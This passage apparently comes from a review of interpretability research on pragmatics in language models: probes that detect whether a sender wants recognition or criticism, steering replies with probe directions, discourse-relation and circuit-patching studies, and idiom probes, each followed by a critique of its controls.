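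When α depended on grade, the pairs' preferences before and after steering correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with almost zero when α was the same for all. But a small α leaves a sentence near its starting point, which could by itself preserve some of the original order. Cho also changed the vectors only after extracting them and never fed them back into the models, so the experiment can't show whether the direction affects what a model writes.

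### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, limited differences in wording by giving messages with different intentions the same ending. In each message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. A message seeking recognition might begin "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", while one seeking criticism might begin "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". Both end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

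Kwon trained linear probes to identify the intention behind a message from the hidden state just before the model's reply. Each intention had eight phrasings, and the probes were always tested on a pair of phrasings left out of training. At the best layer, they identified the intention perfectly in six models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. A classifier given only a list of the words in each message did no better than chance. Probes on the base versions of two of the models were 99% accurate, so instruction tuning did not create this encoding.

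However, the word-list classifier is a weak control because it treats *flaws* and *mistakes* as unrelated, though their static vectors are probably similar. A probe on averaged static vectors would be a stricter comparison. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, which suggests that the model adds something to the individual words' meanings.

These messages also state what the sender wants. In a harder version, the sender says only that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want recognition, or that it is going in their portfolio, which suggests they want criticism. Probes were 87% to 95% accurate across the six models, but the word-list classifier reached 65%, so wording explains part of the result. To check whether the probes were detecting warmth, Kwon also trained them on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy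 was 83% for Qwen2.5-3B and 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Some signal other than warmth therefore carried over to the neutral messages, though only weakly in Llama.

Models don't always use the information that the probes detect in their hidden states. Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted recognition. Adding a direction from a probe's weights to the model's hidden states at layer 30 raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also improved considerably, while the other three models already replied suitably at least 82% of the time. None of 48 random directions of the same length had as large an effect in either of the two Qwen models tested.

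The direction also suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. The share of requests for criticism that received any criticism fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the direction represents intent and doesn't just switch feedback on or off, because it is nearly at right angles to the direction that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is reasonable evidence that the two directions differ, but adding a direction shows only that it can control the reply. Erasing it from a model that already replies suitably would better test whether the model normally relies on it.

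The method worked less well when people described a problem without saying whether they wanted sympathy or a solution. Probes identified which they wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for the word-list classifier, but random directions changed the replies as much as the probe's direction did.

### Discourse relations

Intentions also shape how writers connect sentences. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 23 models and 13 languages to classify the relation between two text spans as one of 17 types, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. The probes used attention scores instead of hidden states. Their inputs were each attention head's highest score within each span and its highest score between the two spans.

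Probes on the best model, Aya-23-35B, were right about 58% of the time, compared with 48% for a separate program trained to classify discourse relations. Contrast relations were among the easiest to identify, and explanations were among the hardest. In most languages, probes trained on all 13 languages did at least as well as probes trained on that language alone, so some of the patterns they use are shared across languages.

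Wording could account for part of this success. An attention head that responds to *but* would help a probe identify contrasts, even if the model represented nothing about the writer's purpose. Eichin and colleagues note that relations with an explicit connective are much easier to classify. Scoring pairs with and without connectives separately would show how much the result depends on them. The probes were also nonlinear, so they don't show that discourse relations are linearly encoded.

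In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) had GPT-2 medium choose between two continuations, *he goes to the canteen* and *the canteen is closed*. The first was correct after *Bob is hungry, so* and the second after *Bob is hungry, but*. They then ran the model on the version with *but* and replaced the signals in some of its connections with those from the version with *so*. Across 13 discourse relations, replacing the signals in about 200 connections restored an average of roughly 90% of the original preference (in this example, for *he goes to the canteen*). Doing the same with 200 random connections had almost no effect.

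The model was therefore using information carried by these connections. But the connective supplied that information, so the experiment tests how GPT-2 processes words like *so* and *but*, not whether it can infer a relation that the writer leaves unmarked. Miao and Kan had also trained the model further on the task, which may have created or strengthened the connections they found. A version of the experiment without connectives could keep *The canteen is closed* fixed and change the sentence before it. The closure is an obstacle after *Bob is hungry* but could be an explanation after *Nobody is eating on campus today*.

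### Idioms

In figurative language, too, the intended meaning differs from the literal one. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish 20 idiomatic expressions, such as *bite the bullet*, from 20 ordinary sentences, such as *the dog is outside*. The probes used each sentence's average hidden state at each layer of two one-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 97.5% in the later layers. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input layer, at 85%, and fell almost to chance by the final layer.

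Individual words alone can explain Gemma's best result, because the input layer has not yet combined information from different words. The same explanation could apply to Llama, because the two groups contain different words throughout and 40 sentences are too few to balance them. A better comparison would use the same phrase in both senses. For example, *spill the beans* can mean revealing a secret or literally spilling beans, depending on the context.

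### The four questions for pragmatics

Research has been clearest about what pragmatic information can be read from hidden states. Probes can detect whether a sender wants recognition or criticism, in some cases even when the sender doesn't say so. For discourse relations and idioms, wording remains a strong alternative explanation for the results. How models store pragmatic information is only partly known. Linear probes are enough to read what the sender wants, but the scalar experiment doesn't establish that models encode the strength of an implicature at all.

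Research has only partly established whether models use pragmatic information. Kwon changed replies by adding a direction, and Miao and Kan changed how GPT-2 responded to connectives, but neither result shows that a model ordinarily infers an unstated meaning and acts on it.

Researchers still disagree about why training produces such information. Results from base models suggest that next-word prediction can produce some of it, but they do not identify which parts of the training text are responsible. Researchers could test this by retraining a model on text without phrases such as *some, but not all*, or without the replies that follow indirect requests. If the retrained model interpreted *some* or *Can you open the window?* more literally than a model trained on an equal amount of unaltered text, the removed text would be part of the cause.
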